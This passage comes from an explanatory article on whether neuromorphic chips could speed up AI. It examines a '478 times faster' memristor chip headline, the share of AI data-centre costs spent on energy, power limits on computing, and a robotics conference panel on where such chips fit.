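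With an input of 4 million tokens, the converted model reportedly began its answer in a tenth of the time Qwen3-4B took. It was faster because most of its layers use forms of attention that need less computation, since they don't compare every token with every earlier one. Spikes didn't contribute, because both models were running on GPUs. With a shorter input of 128,000 tokens, the converted model wrote each new token more slowly than Qwen did, taking 9.0 milliseconds compared with 6.3.

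### "478 times faster"

The headline that Chik reported in July 2026, with a brain-mimicking chip "up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU", sounds like a much larger advance than either of these, but the chip reconstructs the folded surface of a patient's brain from medical images. A company couldn't swap its GPUs for such chips and train language models hundreds of times as fast.

The underlying research is *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), published in *Science*. In the task, a program deforms a surface step by step, checking the error and adjusting the size of the next step. A GPU is poorly suited to this because the steps depend on each other and data keeps moving between memory and processor. The chip avoids that movement and uses the drift that usually spoils analogue calculations.

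The chip was 50 to 478 times as fast as the A100, so the figure in the headline was the top of the range. The comparison combined hardware measurements with simulations, and Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. Compared with other hardware designed for this kind of calculation, the chip was about 4 to 36 times as fast and used 12 to 25 times less power. That is still an excellent result, and surgeons may benefit from it, but most of the 478-fold speedup is due to the general-purpose processor being poorly suited to the task.

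Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same device in its headline. The chip's computing arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres, and it completes one round of its calculation in about 2 milliseconds. Ordinary transistors already switch far faster than neurons fire, so matching the brain's speed at one calculation does not imply that the chip matches the brain's abilities.

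How much a claimed speedup like this would help language models depends on what task the machine was doing and how much of a language model's work is that kind of task. If a chip makes 1% of a training run 478 times as fast, the whole run still takes about 99% as long as before.

### If energy is only a cost

If neuromorphic chips eventually saved a great deal of energy in data centres, how much this sped up AI would depend on whether electricity is mainly an expense or a limit on how many chips companies can run.

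Energy is a small expense in developing AI models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that it made up 2–6% of the cost of developing leading models, compared with 47–65% for hardware and 29–49% for research staff. Even at 6%, using a tenth of the energy would cut the total cost by only 5.4%.

The share has not changed much since, judging by a newer estimate for data centres alone. In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, which would cost about $8.5 billion a year. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is:

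1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

That is 7% of the total cost, so cutting it to a tenth would lower the total by 6.3%. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60%, so the saving would disappear if neuromorphic servers cost 11% more than ordinary ones for the same amount of computation. They might well cost more, because keeping all the memory beside the processor takes many chips. Abreu and colleagues needed 24 chips for a model with 370 million parameters.

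The data centre's cost depends more on how long its equipment lasts than on electricity. According to Epoch AI, the data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted only three years. The extra $4.5 billion is more than seven times the electricity bill.

Making the processors in an AI data centre ten times as efficient would not cut its electricity use by 90%. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. If the chips took exactly half and nothing else changed, a tenfold gain in their efficiency would reduce the total by 45%. More efficient chips would also need less cooling, so the real saving would be somewhat larger, but still less than 90%.

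### If electricity limits how much computing companies can do

A company that can't get more electricity may care about efficiency even if electricity is cheap. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connections has held up AI companies, and that many have turned to on-site generators, mostly burning natural gas. With a fixed supply of electricity, a system that uses half as much energy per calculation can do twice as many calculations.

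Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. A twofold improvement in efficiency at every power-limited site would therefore equal about nine months of growth in chip sales. A company that spent a 6.3% cost saving on more computing would gain less than one month's growth. A doubling would let AI laboratories run many more experiments, and the number they can run may be what limits their research.

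Using the same electricity for twice as much computation would also be expensive, because it means installing twice as much computing capacity. If the new chips cost the same per unit of computation as the old ones, the annual server bill for Epoch AI's model data centre would rise by about $5 billion. A single doubling would also make later progress arrive sooner without making it any faster. Neuromorphic chips would keep gaining on ordinary chips only if they improved faster every year.

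Ordinary chips are improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is 1.7 doublings a year for computing and 1.2 for power, so computation per watt has grown by about 40% a year. At that pace, ordinary hardware makes up a twofold disadvantage in two years. Abreu and colleagues ran their tests in January 2025, and a neuromorphic product based on their work would have to compete with the chips on sale when it appears. Neuromorphic chips can benefit from newer factories too, but only if somebody pays to redesign them.

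Another obstacle is making enough neuromorphic chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. Intel's neuromorphic system Hala Point has only 1,152 chips. Neuromorphic chips would need factories, software and customers on a much larger scale before their efficiency could noticeably reduce AI's total energy use.

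The electricity shortage may also ease. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably meet the demand, because companies willing to pay for the chips can usually afford the power. The company xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Data centres could also free up 76 gigawatts on the existing grid by partly shutting down at peak times, which would reduce their annual energy use by just 0.25%. Training a leading model may need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest American power plant can generate, but companies could spread the work across several linked data centres. These remedies have drawbacks, including air pollution near the turbines, but with them electricity seems more likely to delay the growth of AI than to stop it.

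All of this assumes that the efficient chips can do the work that leading laboratories need. The evidence above is about running finished models, not training them, and SpikingBrain still needed GPUs for training. A chip that can only run models, but does so using little energy, could help generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. But a laboratory can generate thousands of attempts in parallel, which is the kind of work that suits GPUs best.

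### Robots and small devices

Efficiency matters more in a device that runs on a battery. If a sensor uses 90 milliwatts for computing and 10 for everything else, a new chip that cuts the computing to 9 milliwatts reduces the total from 100 to 19, and the battery lasts about five times as long. A walking robot gains less because its motors use most of the power. If the motors use 200 watts and the computer uses 50, the same tenfold saving reduces the total from 250 watts to 205, and a two-hour battery lasts about 26 minutes longer.

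Leiphone's *WRC2026* (in Chinese) describes a panel at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that reached a similar view of where these chips belong. Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich opened it by asking whether the world could supply enough electricity for 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots running on today's computers. The speakers divided a robot's work into three layers: basic movement, quick reactions to what it senses, and slower reasoning. They saw a place for neuromorphic chips in the first two. A touch sensor, for example, detects nothing most of the time, yet an ordinary digital system keeps processing its signals.

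Li Zhaoshi, who heads the AI research institute at MetaX, expected ordinary digital chips to remain better at complex reasoning. MetaX sells GPUs, so Li has an interest in that answer, but the prediction matches Yan and colleagues' calculations for language models. A robot full of neuromorphic sensors would therefore probably still do its planning on conventional hardware, on board or in a data centre.

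Yang Yuxin of the chip company Black Sesame thought neuromorphic chips might reach an acceptable price and performance in three to five years, but full commercial use could take five to eight because the software is far behind. Most AI programmers rely on Nvidia's software, and a more efficient chip is of little use to a robot maker who can't easily run existing models on it.

The panel also discussed robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Two robots of the same model can differ slightly in their joints, and an error of a millimetre may spoil a task. Xu Ningyi, the founder of the company Huixi, therefore argued that the hardware should allow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the robot itself. An efficient chip could make this possible on battery power. Xu proposed adapting a smaller model, derived from a large one, to each task, so the robot would still get most of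 its general knowledge from training in a data centre.
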